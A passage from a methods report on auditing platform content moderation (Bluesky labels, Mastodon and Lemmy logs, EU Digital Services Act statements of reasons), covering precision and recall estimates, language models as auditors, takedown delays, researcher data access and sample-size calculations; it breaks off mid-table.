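Precision was 1.000 for porn but only 0.667 for intolerant and 0.509 for rude. The sample contained equal numbers for each label, so rare labels count for far more in the overall figure than they do in practice. Porn, for example, accounts for 69% of the retrieved labels but only 11% of the sample. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky used it would raise overall precision to about 95%.

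The low score for rude may partly reflect missing context, so it doesn't show that Bluesky's moderators were wrong half the time. Of the rude posts in the sample, 97% were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation. Bluesky's moderators may have read the whole thread. "Sure you did" could be a joke between friends or an insult in a long quarrel. Judging the same replies again within their threads would show how much of the disagreement came from missing context.

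The measure is also lenient, because a label counts as correct if the post was unsafe for any reason. Among the posts labelled self-harm, the researchers found a group containing an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which users had posted to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery. If an annotator considered the photograph too graphic to show without a warning, the self-harm label would count as correct, even though the man had not harmed himself.

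### Estimating recall from 27 posts

Of the 27 unsafe posts that the researchers found among 1,000 random ones, Bluesky had labelled six, so recall was 6/27, or 0.222.

Ten of the 27 were of a kind that software normally labels, such as porn, and Bluesky had caught six of them. The other 17 were of a kind that people usually help label, such as rude posts, and it had caught none. Because these numbers are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 11% to 41% for overall recall and 31% to 83% for the kind that software normally labels.

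The sample also happened to contain few labelled posts. In the whole collection of 1.14 billion posts from which the researchers drew it, about 1% had a label, so 1,000 posts should include about ten. A better estimate would take the number of labelled posts from the whole collection and only the number of missed posts from the sample:

recall = correctly labelled posts / (correctly labelled posts + missed posts)

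If ten in every 1,000 posts have a label and 95% of the labels are right, 9.5 posts per 1,000 are correctly labelled. The researchers found 21 missed posts per 1,000. Recall is then 9.5 / (9.5 + 21), or about 31%, but it could be anywhere from roughly 23% to 40% because the number of missed posts is uncertain. For the automated labels alone, the same calculation gives about 70%.

The totals also give a better estimate of recall for the labels that involve people. If 17 in 1,000 posts deserved one of them, about 24 million of the 1.41 billion posts that users wrote in 2025 should have received one. Bluesky applied the four labels in this group about 524,000 times, so its recall would be around 2% at most.

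All these estimates depend on how strictly the annotators judged posts, particularly for rudeness. The two main annotators agreed on 91% of the posts across both samples, but colleagues on the same research team may share a standard that Bluesky's users and moderators don't. If a different team had considered eight of the 17 posts acceptable, the original recall figure would have been 32% instead of 22%. Annotators who know which sample a post comes from may also expect labelled posts to be harmful. Judgments from outside annotators who didn't know which posts had labels would be more convincing.

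Users can label their own adult content, so a post that Bluesky's software misses may still be hidden from people who want to avoid it. If an artist had already tagged a nude drawing, it wouldn't matter much that the software failed to tag it again. An auditor should therefore count self-labelled posts separately.

### Labels that overlap

Singh and colleagues grouped the labelled posts by topic to see how Bluesky uses each label. Bluesky defines "intolerant" as discrimination against protected groups, but posts with this label also included mockery of Donald Trump and his supporters. Posts labelled "rude" included misogynistic slurs, which could equally count as intolerant. Images of self-inflicted wounds appeared under both "self-harm" and "graphic-media".

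The choice of label can change what users see. By default, Bluesky's app hides posts labeled "rude" but only puts a warning on those labeled "intolerant". If two moderators agree that a misogynistic reply breaks the rules but one labels it "rude" and the other labels an identical copy "intolerant", the app hides the first and puts a warning on the second. Auditors would miss this inconsistency if they checked only whether each post had a label. But if they required identical labels, they would also count differences that don't change the default treatment, since "self-harm" and "graphic-media" both lead to a warning.

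### Language models as auditors

Singh and colleagues judged 2,000 posts by hand, but a language model could judge millions. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such models agree with people.

The researchers collected at least 520 posts for each of the labels rude, intolerant and threat, along with random posts that had no label. Two of them independently judged 520 posts labelled rude and 786 random ones by Bluesky's one-sentence definition of rudeness. Seven language models then judged the posts by the same definition. Three of the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

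On the rude test, Bluesky and the two researchers agreed with each other on 83% to 92% of posts, depending on the pair. The models agreed with Bluesky on 84% to 91%. The models agreed with Bluesky about as often as the researchers did, and the small models did about as well as the large commercial ones.

These posts were easier to judge than much of what moderators see, because the unlabelled ones were a random selection and mostly harmless. Several language models did no better than chance on disputed Reddit comments. Chou and colleagues also left out replies, although 96% of the posts labelled rude in Singh and colleagues' data were replies. A model that recognizes a rude standalone post may still misread sarcasm in an argument.

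Where the human judges were unanimous, the models recognized 95% to 98% of rude posts and correctly cleared 91% to 96% of the others. When checking for intolerance and threats, the models cleared at least 98% of harmless posts, but most missed considerably more violations than they did for rudeness. The study's abstract reverses this pattern. The methods section mentions the researchers' own annotations only for rudeness, so Bluesky may have been the only human judge for the other two labels.

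Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted three of the models, blocked between 255 and 324 posts in the threat test, depending on the model. The researchers counted every blocked post as a "yes". This is a reasonable choice for a moderation tool, but it means that the scores partly measure Azure's content filter rather than the models. An auditor would have to report these refusals separately or use a model without such a filter.

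Even a small error rate becomes a serious problem when auditors use a model to search for rare violations. Chou and colleagues started with 4.3 million text-only English posts, of which Bluesky had labelled only 26 as rude. A model that wrongly flags 4% of harmless posts would flag more than 170,000 of them. An auditor could then accuse Bluesky of missing a very large number of rude posts, when most of them were harmless.

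If the model's error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them:

actual share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of harmless posts that the model clears, and sensitivity is another name for recall. Suppose both are 96% and the model flags 6% of random posts. The share of rude posts is then 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. If specificity is 95% and sensitivity is unchanged, the share is only about 1.1%. Overestimating specificity by one percentage point would therefore roughly double the estimated amount of rudeness on Bluesky.

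It would be safer to use the model to choose posts for people to judge. In the first example, about 35% of the flagged posts would actually be rude, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen posts. People would also need to check a random sample of the posts the model cleared, to find the kinds of rude posts it misses.

The auditor's model can also create false evidence of bias. If it classifies harmless slang in one dialect as abuse, Bluesky will appear to leave a lot of abuse in that dialect unlabelled. The auditor would have to measure the model's error rates for each group before comparing Bluesky's. It is also sensible to use a different model from the platform's, since a copy of the same model would make the same errors and so fail to detect them.

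The instructions a model receives also matter. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) draws on Bluesky's short label descriptions, its broader Community Guidelines and the detailed rules in its published code. A model that receives only the short description may label content differently from a moderator who is correctly following a more detailed rule. The models Chou and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but they would still need instructions that specify which rule to apply.

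### Tests that the stream makes possible

No published study appears to have tested whether Bluesky gives near-identical posts the same label. Singh and colleagues came closest when they investigated why its software missed harmful images. For each of 336 single-image posts with an automated label, they searched 40 million other posts for the most similar unlabelled image. They then ran both sets of images through the commercial classifier and Bluesky's published rules.

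The rules flagged 311 of the labelled images, so this reconstruction of Bluesky's system worked well. They also flagged 47 of the unlabelled lookalikes. Annotators checked the remaining 289 and judged 36 unsafe. In 22 of these, the classifier's score was fairly high but below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, the classifier had detected something suggestive, such as cleavage, for which Bluesky had no rule.

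The researchers are wrong to treat the 36 misses, 10.7% of the lookalikes, as a minimum for the loss of recall, because recall concerns only harmful posts and most of the lookalikes were harmless. The 47 images that the rules flagged but Bluesky hadn't labelled are more interesting for an audit of consistency. Bluesky may have changed its rules or classifier, or withdrawn some labels after appeals. If it did neither, its software treated similar images differently even though they all met its own criteria.

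An auditor could test consistency directly by checking whether Bluesky gives exact copies of an image the same label. Each image file on Bluesky has an identifier computed from its contents, so the auditor can find posts with the same file without looking at the images. Suppose 200 posts contain the same image, and Bluesky labelled 190 of them as porn. If the ten exceptions all date from before June, Bluesky probably changed a rule or the classifier that month. If they all come from a few popular accounts, those accounts may be getting special treatment. If they are scattered at random, the software may sometimes fail to scan an image.

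This works for images because Bluesky sends every uploaded image and video to the classifier, so a missing label normally means that the software checked the file and didn't apply one. A missing label on text is harder to interpret because the label stream doesn't include reports or decisions to leave a post alone. If two users post the same insult and only one receives the rude label, a moderator may have cleared the other, or nobody may have reported it.

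Unlike the EU's statements of reasons, most Bluesky posts have a language tag, so an auditor could also compare languages. English accounted for 97% of the posts labelled rude in 2025, and Japanese for no more than about 1%. But in April 2024, Balduf and colleagues counted more than 700,000 users posting in Japanese and about 800,000 in English. The mix of users has changed since then, and Japanese users may be more polite or report each other less. Bluesky may also be leaving much of the abuse in Japanese unlabelled. Fluent speakers could check this by judging random replies in both languages.

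Political bias can be tested in a similar way. Many of the posts that Bluesky took down or labelled as threats called for violence against Trump, Elon Musk or other figures on the right. This could reflect what Bluesky's users write, so an auditor would need to compare how often Bluesky labels equally violent posts about politicians on the left. Bluesky also runs separate labelers to comply with national laws, and these issue so few labels that an auditor could read every decision. In 2025, Germany's labeler issued 68 labels, Turkey's 31 and Brazil's 16. The posts hidden in Turkey included criticism and satire of the governing party.

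Tests for drift have to account for changes in the app. In October 2025, Bluesky began an experiment that makes toxic replies less visible, and daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%. Since moderators rely heavily on reports to find rude posts, they may now apply fewer labels even if their standards have not changed.

Bluesky could soon withdraw more labels for a similar reason. Until October 2026, it usually didn't notify users when it labelled their posts as adult content (Rodericks, 2026, *Introducing the moderation inbox*). The app now has an inbox where users can see and appeal moderation decisions.

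## Published block lists and moderation logs on Mastodon and Lemmy

Mastodon, a network for short posts, and Lemmy, a discussion site like Reddit, have no central moderation team. Thousands of independent servers exchange posts, much as email providers exchange messages, so someone with an account on one server can follow and answer people on another. Each server's administrators set its rules and directly control only that server. If someone on another server harasses their users, they can hide that person's posts locally, ask that server's administrators to step in, or block the whole server (defederation).

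### Why servers can disagree

When an artist posts a nude drawing, copies go to the servers where the artist has followers. A server for teachers may remove its copy while the artist's own server keeps the original. An auditor who pooled the two servers' records would find opposite decisions on the same image, but outcome consistency only requires similar decisions under the same rule. According to Lemmy's *Moderation*, two servers' rules can even contradict each other. Bluesky has less of this problem because every user gets the company's own labels by default.

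A fair test would compare similar posts on one server during a period when its rules stayed the same. On Lemmy, the test should usually cover one community at a time, because communities can add their own rules. The auditor should also check whose posts the rules cover. Under its policy, the Lemmy server lemm.ee generally did not apply its rules to outsiders posting on other servers, even though its members could see those posts, so leniency toward those outsiders would have been intentional.

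Block lists are harder to test in this way. If an administrator blocks one server over hate speech but not another, the list doesn't show whether they judged the second less harmful or had never heard of it. An auditor could at least limit the comparison to servers whose posts had reached the administrator's users.

### Who publishes a block list

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 of them (20.1%) published a block list, and 169 of those gave reasons. These were the most common ones:

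| Reason | Share of the 169 servers |
|---|---|
| Spam | 69.8% |
| Harassment or trolling | 50.3% |
| Bots | 47.3% |
| Hate speech | 37.9% |
| Child sexual abuse material | 33.7% |
| Misinformation | 29.6% |
| Facebook or Meta | 23.7% |

The percentages are shares of servers, not of blocks. A server that blocked one spammer and 300 hate sites would count once under each heading, so the table doesn't show that spam causes the most blocks.

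The 169 servers are only 9% of those examined and may not be typical. Among servers with at least 1,000 active users, 45.3% published their lists, compared with 13.9% of those with 10 to 24. Administrators who explain their blocks may also choose them more carefully than those who don't.

Many administrators start from a list that someone else compiled. FediCheck applies shared lists automatically, and FediBlockHole copies blocks from other servers. Two servers with matching lists may therefore not have made their decisions independently. One shared list, Seirdy Tier-0, includes a server only if at least 15 of 27 source lists block it. If 14 of those sources had copied the same block from each other, only one more would be needed to add the server. The list's maintainer doesn't name the sources, so outsiders can't check whether they copied each other.

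Copying can also spread bias. The maintainers of a shared list called Garden Fence acknowledge that it favours English-language sources. A server that relied on it might block abusive English-language servers thoroughly but miss equally abusive Portuguese-language ones.

Automatic copying may soon become more common. Mastodon 5.0, released on 2 December 2026, included an experimental first step toward letting administrators apply outside lists automatically or after manual review (Mastodon, 2026). A server's blocks could then change suddenly because somebody edited a shared list, and an auditor could mistake the change for drift in the server's own standards.

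### What happens after a block

An auditor who knows when a block began can compare behaviour before and after it. For *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) downloaded the public block lists of Mastodon and Pleroma, a similar program, every day and dated each block by the first day it appeared. They collected 7,445 blocks and about 104 million posts between April 2021 and May 2022.

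The researchers wanted to know whether a block changes how much people post and how toxic their posts are. They could not use most blocks because they needed active users who had previously replied to someone on the other server. That left 214 blocks, which affected 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on the servers that blocked them.

The researchers matched each account affected by a block with a similar unaffected one, and followed both for 13 weeks before and after the block. They then used a difference-in-differences model, which compares the change in the affected accounts with the change in their matches. This removes trends that affect everyone, such as a summer drop in activity.

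The median number of posts by people on blocked servers fell from 18.5 in the week before the block to 13 in the week after, while the median for matched accounts stayed at 20.5. The modeled effect was −0.241 on a logarithmic scale, or about 21% fewer posts than expected from the matched accounts (e^−0.241 ≈ 0.786).

Colglazier and colleagues found no such change on the servers that did the blocking, but their 95% interval runs from a 22% drop to a 7% rise, so the loss could have been as large as on the blocked servers. They also detected no effect on toxicity, which they measured with an automated classifier. That isn't surprising, because users of a blocked server don't normally receive a notice explaining what they did wrong.

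The study measures the effects of blocks, not whether administrators chose their targets consistently. But an auditor could use the same design to look for drift in moderation decisions. If a community switched to an automatic moderator on a known date, the auditor could compare its removals before and after the switch with those of similar communities that kept their old methods.

Daily copies can also reveal reversals, though not reliably. The researchers excluded 1,347 blocks, or 18%, because the public record of each lasted less than 92 days. Some administrators probably changed their minds, but a block also disappears from view when a server closes or stops publishing its list.

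### What Lemmy's log contains

Lemmy's log covers individual posts and users, so it is much more useful than a block list for testing whether outcomes are consistent. The log is also less selective than Reddit's public logs, which exist only where moderators opted in. The default settings in code from Lemmy (2022) make a server public but hide moderators' names from ordinary readers.

In version 0.18.2 of Lemmy, the moderation log covered 15 kinds of action. Moderators can remove or lock a post, remove a comment, or ban a user from a community. Administrators can also ban a user from the whole server or purge content, which deletes it completely. Approving a reported post is not among the 15, so a decision to leave one up normally produces no entry.

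Lemmy's *Federation* contains a sample of the message that a server sends when a moderator removes a comment:

| Part of the message | Content |
|---|---|
| Moderator | lemmy_beta, on a server called Enterprise |
| Removed item | Comment 1, on a server called DS9 |
| Community | "main", on Enterprise |
| Action | Delete |
| Reason | "bad comment" |

The developers made up this example, but moderators do write the reason in their own words. "Bad comment" doesn't identify a rule, so an auditor couldn't tell which other comments to compare it with.

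The message also identifies the comment without repeating its text. Lemmy has hidden removed comments from visitors who aren't logged in, and purging a comment deletes its text. Auditors should save comments as users post them, since they may not be able to recover removed text from the log.

One entry can also stand for many removals, because moderators who ban someone can choose to remove all of that person's earlier posts. If they removed one user's 500 comments through a ban and another user's comments one by one, counting entries would greatly understate the first case.

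### How entries travel between servers

When a moderator removes a comment, the community's home server forwards the removal, and any later reversal, to the servers where people follow that community. A single removal can therefore appear in hundreds of logs, so the number of logs doesn't show how many administrators agreed with it. But if an administrator removes a post from a community on another server, the removal takes effect only on the administrator's own server.

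Different servers can show different versions of the same moderation log. In May 2026, a user called felsiq looked up another person's record on three servers. The person's home server showed many moderation actions going back years, a second server showed many but not all of them, and a third showed none. Another user explained that the third server, which runs a compatible program called PieFed, had chosen not to publish its log. The gaps on the second server could come from delays, removals that applied only locally, or communities that nobody there followed.

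An auditor should therefore start with the log on the community's home server. The copies on other servers are still useful for checking whether removals are reported consistently. If several of those copies list a removal that the home server's log doesn't, the home server's log is probably incomplete.

Software updates can also change what the log records. According to Lemmy's release notes, some actions from other servers produced no log entries until the developers fixed this. An auditor testing for drift should therefore check the release notes.

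### Automation without a marker

There seems to be no reliable figure for how much moderation on these networks is automated. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, describes a survey by IFTAS, an organisation that supports volunteer moderators. The survey covered over 400 servers with about a third of the network's known accounts. Among servers with more than ten accounts, 58% had all-volunteer moderation teams. Operators wanted spam detection more than any other tool, and 60% of respondents wanted the option of handing bot and spam defence to shared services. These results suggest that people still do much of the moderation, though volunteers can also run bots.

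One such bot is LemmyAutomod, by RikudouSage. Administrators give it text patterns, and it can instantly ban a user whose name, email address, post or comment matches one, or report the user for manual review. The same kind of keyword matching led to removals of harmless comments on Reddit.

Lemmy's log doesn't appear to have a field that marks an action as automated. The purge records in Lemmy's code, for example, contain the administrator, an optional reason and the time. A bot acts through an account whose name might identify it as a bot, but the default settings hide that name from most readers. As with Bluesky's labels, an auditor would have to rely on indirect signs, such as very fast decisions or hundreds of entries with identical reasons, although a person can also paste the same reason every time.

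Automation may also become more varied. The beta of Lemmy 1.0, which Lemmy's developers announced in 2026, supports plugins in several programming languages. An administrator could presumably use a plugin to connect a language model, and the model's decisions might look the same in the log as a volunteer's.

### An audit that could use Lemmy's log

Researchers don't appear to have used the log for an audit yet. *User Sentiments and Dynamics in the Decentralized Web* (Nunes, 2023) studied Lemmy using 48,272 comments, a survey and interviews. *Exploring Left-Wing Extremism on the Decentralized Web* (2025) analysed posts and user activity on a single Lemmy server.

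A small team could run a useful audit in a few months:

1. Choose several busy communities and save every new comment, along with daily copies of the rules and the home server's log.
2. Search for near-identical comments in the same community and check whether moderators removed all the copies.
3. Ask several people to judge a random sample of removed and untouched comments by the community's rules, without telling them what the moderators decided.
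4. Compare the error rates for local users and users from other servers.

*API Client for 'Lemmy'* (Nguyen, 2023) is a package for the programming language R that can download Lemmy's moderation log, although it may need updating for Lemmy 1.0. Newer Lemmy code also allows searches of the log by post, comment or affected user.

The last step is possible because every full username includes the user's home server. This lets auditors compare users by server without guessing anyone's politics or ethnicity. The comparison is useful because moderators might well favour their own server's members.

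Suppose local users wrote 20,000 comments and outsiders wrote 5,000, and moderators removed 200 from each group. If the judges find that 10% of the local removals and 20% of the outsider removals were mistakes, then moderators wrongly removed 20 of the 20,000 local comments (0.1%) and 40 of the 5,000 outsider comments (0.8%). A harmless comment would be about eight times as likely to be removed if an outsider wrote it.

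With 200 removals per group, the audit would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring missed violations would require a much larger sample.

The audit could not easily compare individual moderators on servers that hide their names. It might show that a community removed half the copies of an insult, but not whether one strict volunteer made those removals. Researchers could ask the administrators to replace each name with a permanent code number.

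### Privacy costs

A public log can attach an accusation to a username for years. If a moderator bans someone for "hate speech" and reverses the ban the next day, anyone who saved the first entry still has it. Copies on other servers also make a mistaken entry hard to retract.

Moderators face risks too, particularly volunteers who remove threats or extremist posts. Even if a moderator's own server hides their name, another server could reveal it, because the removal message includes the moderator's account and each server decides whether its log shows names.

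When felsiq asked about the missing log entries, they didn't link to the user or the post because they worried people would gang up on the user or the moderator. Researchers took similar care with Reddit's private logs for *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), working with moderators to decide what to anonymize or leave out.

Logs can also expose people's data without their consent. In April 2026, Lemmy (2026) reported that security researchers had found a flaw in its development version that exposed data from private communities through several views, including the moderation log.

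An auditor can reduce these risks by publishing only totals and replacing usernames with code numbers. Quotations need more care, because someone could search the web for a distinctive sentence and find a copy of the comment with its author's name.

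## Checks that need data from outside the log

The EU's statements of reasons don't include the posts they concern, so auditors need other data to test the decisions. Some researchers have compared the statements with platforms' written rules, and others have used the statements' dates to simulate how far illegal posts spread. Auditors usually have to get the posts themselves from the platform.

### Matching statements to written rules

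A statement of reasons should let the reader find the rule that the platform applied. In *Linking Transparency and Accountability*, Esser and Spanakis (2025) tested whether software could find that rule for TikTok's statements. They divided five TikTok policy documents into 124 passages and picked 100 different statements at random. For each statement, two legal research assistants independently chose the passages that fitted best. Esser and Spanakis then compared the assistants' choices with several programs' rankings of the passages.

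The best program put a correct passage first for 71% of statements and in its top five for 89%. It combined a keyword search with a model that compares meanings. The researchers chose the mix by comparing results on these same statements, so it may do slightly worse on new ones. GPT-4o scored only 40% and GPT-4.1 25%, but both models are old and, judging by the round scores, may have been tested on as few as 20 statements.

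In 2024, Aspromonte and colleagues tried a more elaborate method, in which several language-model agents worked together to link statements to a platform's terms. Esser and Spanakis point out that this can be expensive and that one agent's error can carry over to the next.

The assistants agreed on 68% of their judgments, with an average Cohen's kappa of only 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Together, these figures imply that chance alone would produce about 58% agreement, which is far too high for a choice among 124 passages, so they probably describe mostly the assistants' ratings of how clear each statement was. The researchers instead take the low agreement as a sign that the matching is ambiguous.

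The examples are better evidence of ambiguity. In one statement, TikTok said it does not allow the promotion of gambling. One assistant linked this to a general passage about gambling, and the other to a list of things banned from branded content. Either could be right, depending on what was in the video.

Even a perfect match would not show that TikTok made the right decision. Its most common explanation, about harassment and trolling, appears in over 36% of the 1.2 billion statements the researchers collected. A program would link all of these statements to the same passage, whether TikTok had removed a real threat or a harmless joke, because neither the statements nor the passage describe the video.

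Matching logged statements against a platform's rules can still detect statements that fit no rule or cite one the platform had already dropped. The European Commission keeps a public database of dated versions of platforms' terms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* used it to compare the rules of 31 services with the Transparency Database's categories. An auditor who finds a sudden change in a platform's decisions could use the dated versions to check whether the relevant rule changed at the same time.

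The same study found that the categories overlap. The catch-all category has a subcategory for age restrictions, which "protection of minors" also covers. Two platforms could therefore correctly file the same violation under different categories, so a difference in categories is weak evidence of inconsistent moderation.

### How long illegal posts stayed up

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used about 513,000 statements from 2024 in which five platforms gave illegality as the ground. They measured the time from posting to removal and fitted a curve to each platform's delays:

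share of posts still up after t days = e^(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the average delay. After τ days, 37% of the posts are still up, and half are gone after about 0.69τ.

| Platform | Statements | Average delay (τ) | Half removed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 4 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 21 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 60 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 94 days |
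| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 198 days |

The curve fits short delays reasonably well but underestimates the number of very long ones, so the researchers call these averages optimistic. The averages also leave out illegal posts that the platforms never removed.

YouTube looks almost 50 times slower than TikTok, but 92% of YouTube's statements concerned copyright, a category with no figure for TikTok. For hate speech, the average was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. For child endangerment, it was 88 days on YouTube and one on TikTok. YouTube's average for privacy violations was 2,362 days, or about six and a half years. People may often ask YouTube to take down old videos, so this average doesn't necessarily mean that YouTube takes years to answer them.

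To estimate how these delays affect users, the researchers simulated a social network of about 10,000 accounts, with follower links taken from Twitter. Simulated users posted new messages or reshared ones from their feeds, and 1% of new messages were illegal. At each step, every illegal message had a fixed chance of removal, which the researchers set to produce a given average delay. They ran the simulation 70 times for each setting and compared the results with 70 runs without removals.

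In this model, removal after an average delay of under nine hours cut the amount of illegal content in feeds, and the number of people who saw it, by 95% or more. Removal after an average of one day cut views by only about 60%, and removal after more than 46 days had almost no effect on how much illegal content was in circulation. Under the model's assumptions, removals at Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube came too late to make a significant difference.

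That conclusion is least convincing for YouTube. The model assumes that people see posts mainly because someone they follow shared them, which usually happens soon after posting. People can find a pirated film through search or recommendations for years, so removing it after nine months could still prevent many views.

Two platforms can have the same removal counts but very different removal times. For example, each might remove 1,000 illegal posts, one within an hour and the other after three months. The delay between posting and removal includes both the time before anyone noticed the post and the time the platform took to decide. Most platforms gave a median of under 24 hours from notice to action in their transparency reports for 2024, so much of the delay probably came before detection. Truong and colleagues recommend adding the date of detection or notice to each statement. Without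 that date, an auditor looking for drift can't tell whether a platform has become slower at finding posts or at judging them.

### Comparing statements with internal records

Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, proposed two checks. One compares transparency reports with the database, as Trujillo and colleagues later did for eight platforms. The other compares the database with a platform's internal records:

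1. Obtain all the content that the platform moderated in a given period, with its dates and internal flags.
2. Use AI to classify the content by type of violation.
3. Work out what statement of reasons the platform should have filed for each item.
4. Compare these with the statements in the database and have people review the differences.

The paper describes the method but does not test it on a platform. The method could find decisions that a platform never logged, such as the actions missing from X's entries, and decisions logged under the wrong category, or logged as manual when software made them. It could not find rule-breaking posts that the platform left up, because it starts from moderated content.

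If an auditor used AI to compare the log with a platform's internal records, the AI's errors would look like the platform's errors, as with language models that check Bluesky's labels. Some of the comparison doesn't need AI, because every statement carries the platform's identifier. If the platform supplied the same identifiers with its internal records, the auditor could match those records to the statements exactly and count the missing entries.

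Independent auditors already have the access these checks need. Article 37 requires each very large platform to pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year, and to give the firm access to its data and premises. Auditors vary in how far they use this access to check moderation records. Ernst & Young, for example, reportedly did not fully reconcile Instagram's statements with its transparency reports.

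Companies were still publishing the 2026 audits and risk assessments at the start of December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that child safety dominates these documents and that they do not address whether platforms keep users safe. Auditors can be critical of the companies that pay them, as FTI Consulting was when it rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

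In this round, TikTok reported that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. An audit of moderation would have to estimate the total amount of synthetic content to show how much TikTok missed.

### What researchers can request

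Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms. Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts anyone can view. Article 40(4) covers internal data and is open only to vetted researchers. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) explains that researchers outside the EU can also apply, provided they work for a non-profit institution and study systemic risks to the EU.

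Detailed rules on researchers' access to platforms' internal data came into force in October 2025 through a delegated act, a regulation that the European Commission adopts to supplement a law. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A researcher applies to a national regulator and explains the research question, the data required and why no other source would do. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides on the application and sends the platform a formal request. The platform then provides the data or asks for changes, and the two sides can go through mediation. Most applications will probably end up in Ireland and the Netherlands, where most of the largest platforms are established, and could overload the regulators there.

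A study of unequal moderation should qualify, because the law lists harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk and names moderation systems among the factors that can contribute to such risks. The researcher could also show that the data is not available elsewhere. Goanta and colleagues found no moderation data in TikTok's research interface or in the personal data that users can download.

The "standoff" in the title is that researchers must specify the data they want without knowing what a platform stores. An auditor might request the classifier's score for every removed post, and the platform might reply that it doesn't keep them. The paper warns of such denials but documents none. The delegated act provides for inventories of platforms' data, which could make a false denial harder.

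*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) provides more direct evidence of reluctance, drawn from meetings with representatives of several platforms. Some representatives suggested that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platform test them. Others alluded to legal action against researchers. A platform that ran the tests itself would also choose which posts to count, so the results could not serve as an independent audit.

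Enforcement has so far focused on access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to obtain this data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same reason, in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. In October 2026 *Towards More Granular Reasoning* still described access under Article 40 as unreliable, though the work it cites for this predates the delegated act.

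Reddit may soon offer a useful test. The Commission designated it a very large online platform in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The extra duties apply four months after designation, so around now. Vetted researchers could then request moderation logs from communities that never made them public, even as Reddit closes its older public data feeds.

### Why the posts are not in the public log

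Audits would be much easier if the EU database included the moderated posts, but publishing them could harm the people in them. If a platform removed an intimate photo shared without consent, publishing it in the database would repeat the offence. Removing the user's name would often not be enough, because a post can reveal its author's health, religion or workplace, or name somebody else.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its guidance on the Digital Services Act (DSA) in September 2026. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) has sections on notices, statements of reasons and complaints, but none on the public database or researcher access. The guidelines favour data minimisation, the principle of using no more personal data than a purpose requires. That principle supports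 keeping posts out of a log that anyone can download while letting a few vetted researchers see a sample.

Researchers can work on the most sensitive data in a secure processing environment, a controlled system from which they can take only their results. The public log could also include more information. Truong and colleagues suggest linking statements about the same account in a way that protects privacy, for example with a code number. An auditor could then see whether a thousand removals concerned a thousand users or one.

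### An audit design

Suppose an auditor with access to internal data wants to know whether a platform's software enforces its hate speech rule equally well in German and Danish. The audit could work like this:

1. Choose a three-month period in which the rule did not change. For each language, draw a random sample of the posts that the software removed, including any that the platform later restored, and another of the posts that nobody acted on.
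2. Mix the samples and have two fluent speakers judge each post by the platform's rule, without knowing what the platform decided. A third settles disagreements. They should see the whole conversation, which the annotators in the Bluesky study did not.
3. Have bilingual annotators judge some posts in both languages. If the Danish team is simply stricter than the German one, the platform will appear to make fewer wrongful removals in Danish.
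4. Set aside 500 posts per language and run them through the platform's software every month, without publishing them.

The auditor uses the fixed posts to test for drift, and should also run them twice on the same day, since a language model may give different answers to the same question. If 10 decisions change between two runs on one day and 55 change between January and February, the software has probably changed. The platform should not know which posts are in the test, or it could adjust its software to pass.

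An auditor can calculate precision directly from the removed posts. Because precision also depends on the base rate, the auditor should use the platform's post counts to calculate false positive rates as well.

Measuring what the software missed takes far more work. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many posts people would have to judge. If 1% of the posts left up break the rule, it takes 9,508 randomly chosen posts to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence. If only 0.1% do, it takes 95,941.

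Stratified sampling reduces the number of posts that people must judge. A classifier sorts the posts into groups by how likely they are to break the rule, people judge a random sample from each group, and the auditor weights the results by group size. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, because people make all the final judgments. In a trial on six Reddit communities, the method cut the number of judgments by 15% to 42%.

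The same trial put recall of personal attacks at no more than 10% in r/politics and no more than 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because Wei and colleagues did not have the text of the removed comments and counted every removal as a personal attack. Moderators of r/legaladvice remove many comments for being off topic, so the true figure there could be much lower.

### How many removed posts to judge

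Suppose precision is 95% in German and 90% in Danish, a gap of five percentage points. The number of removed posts that the auditor needs from each language is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two precision values. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. This gives

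n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 = 431.2

so the auditor needs 432 posts per language, or 864 in total. The same gap is harder to detect when precision is lower:

| Precision in the two languages | Removed posts needed per language |
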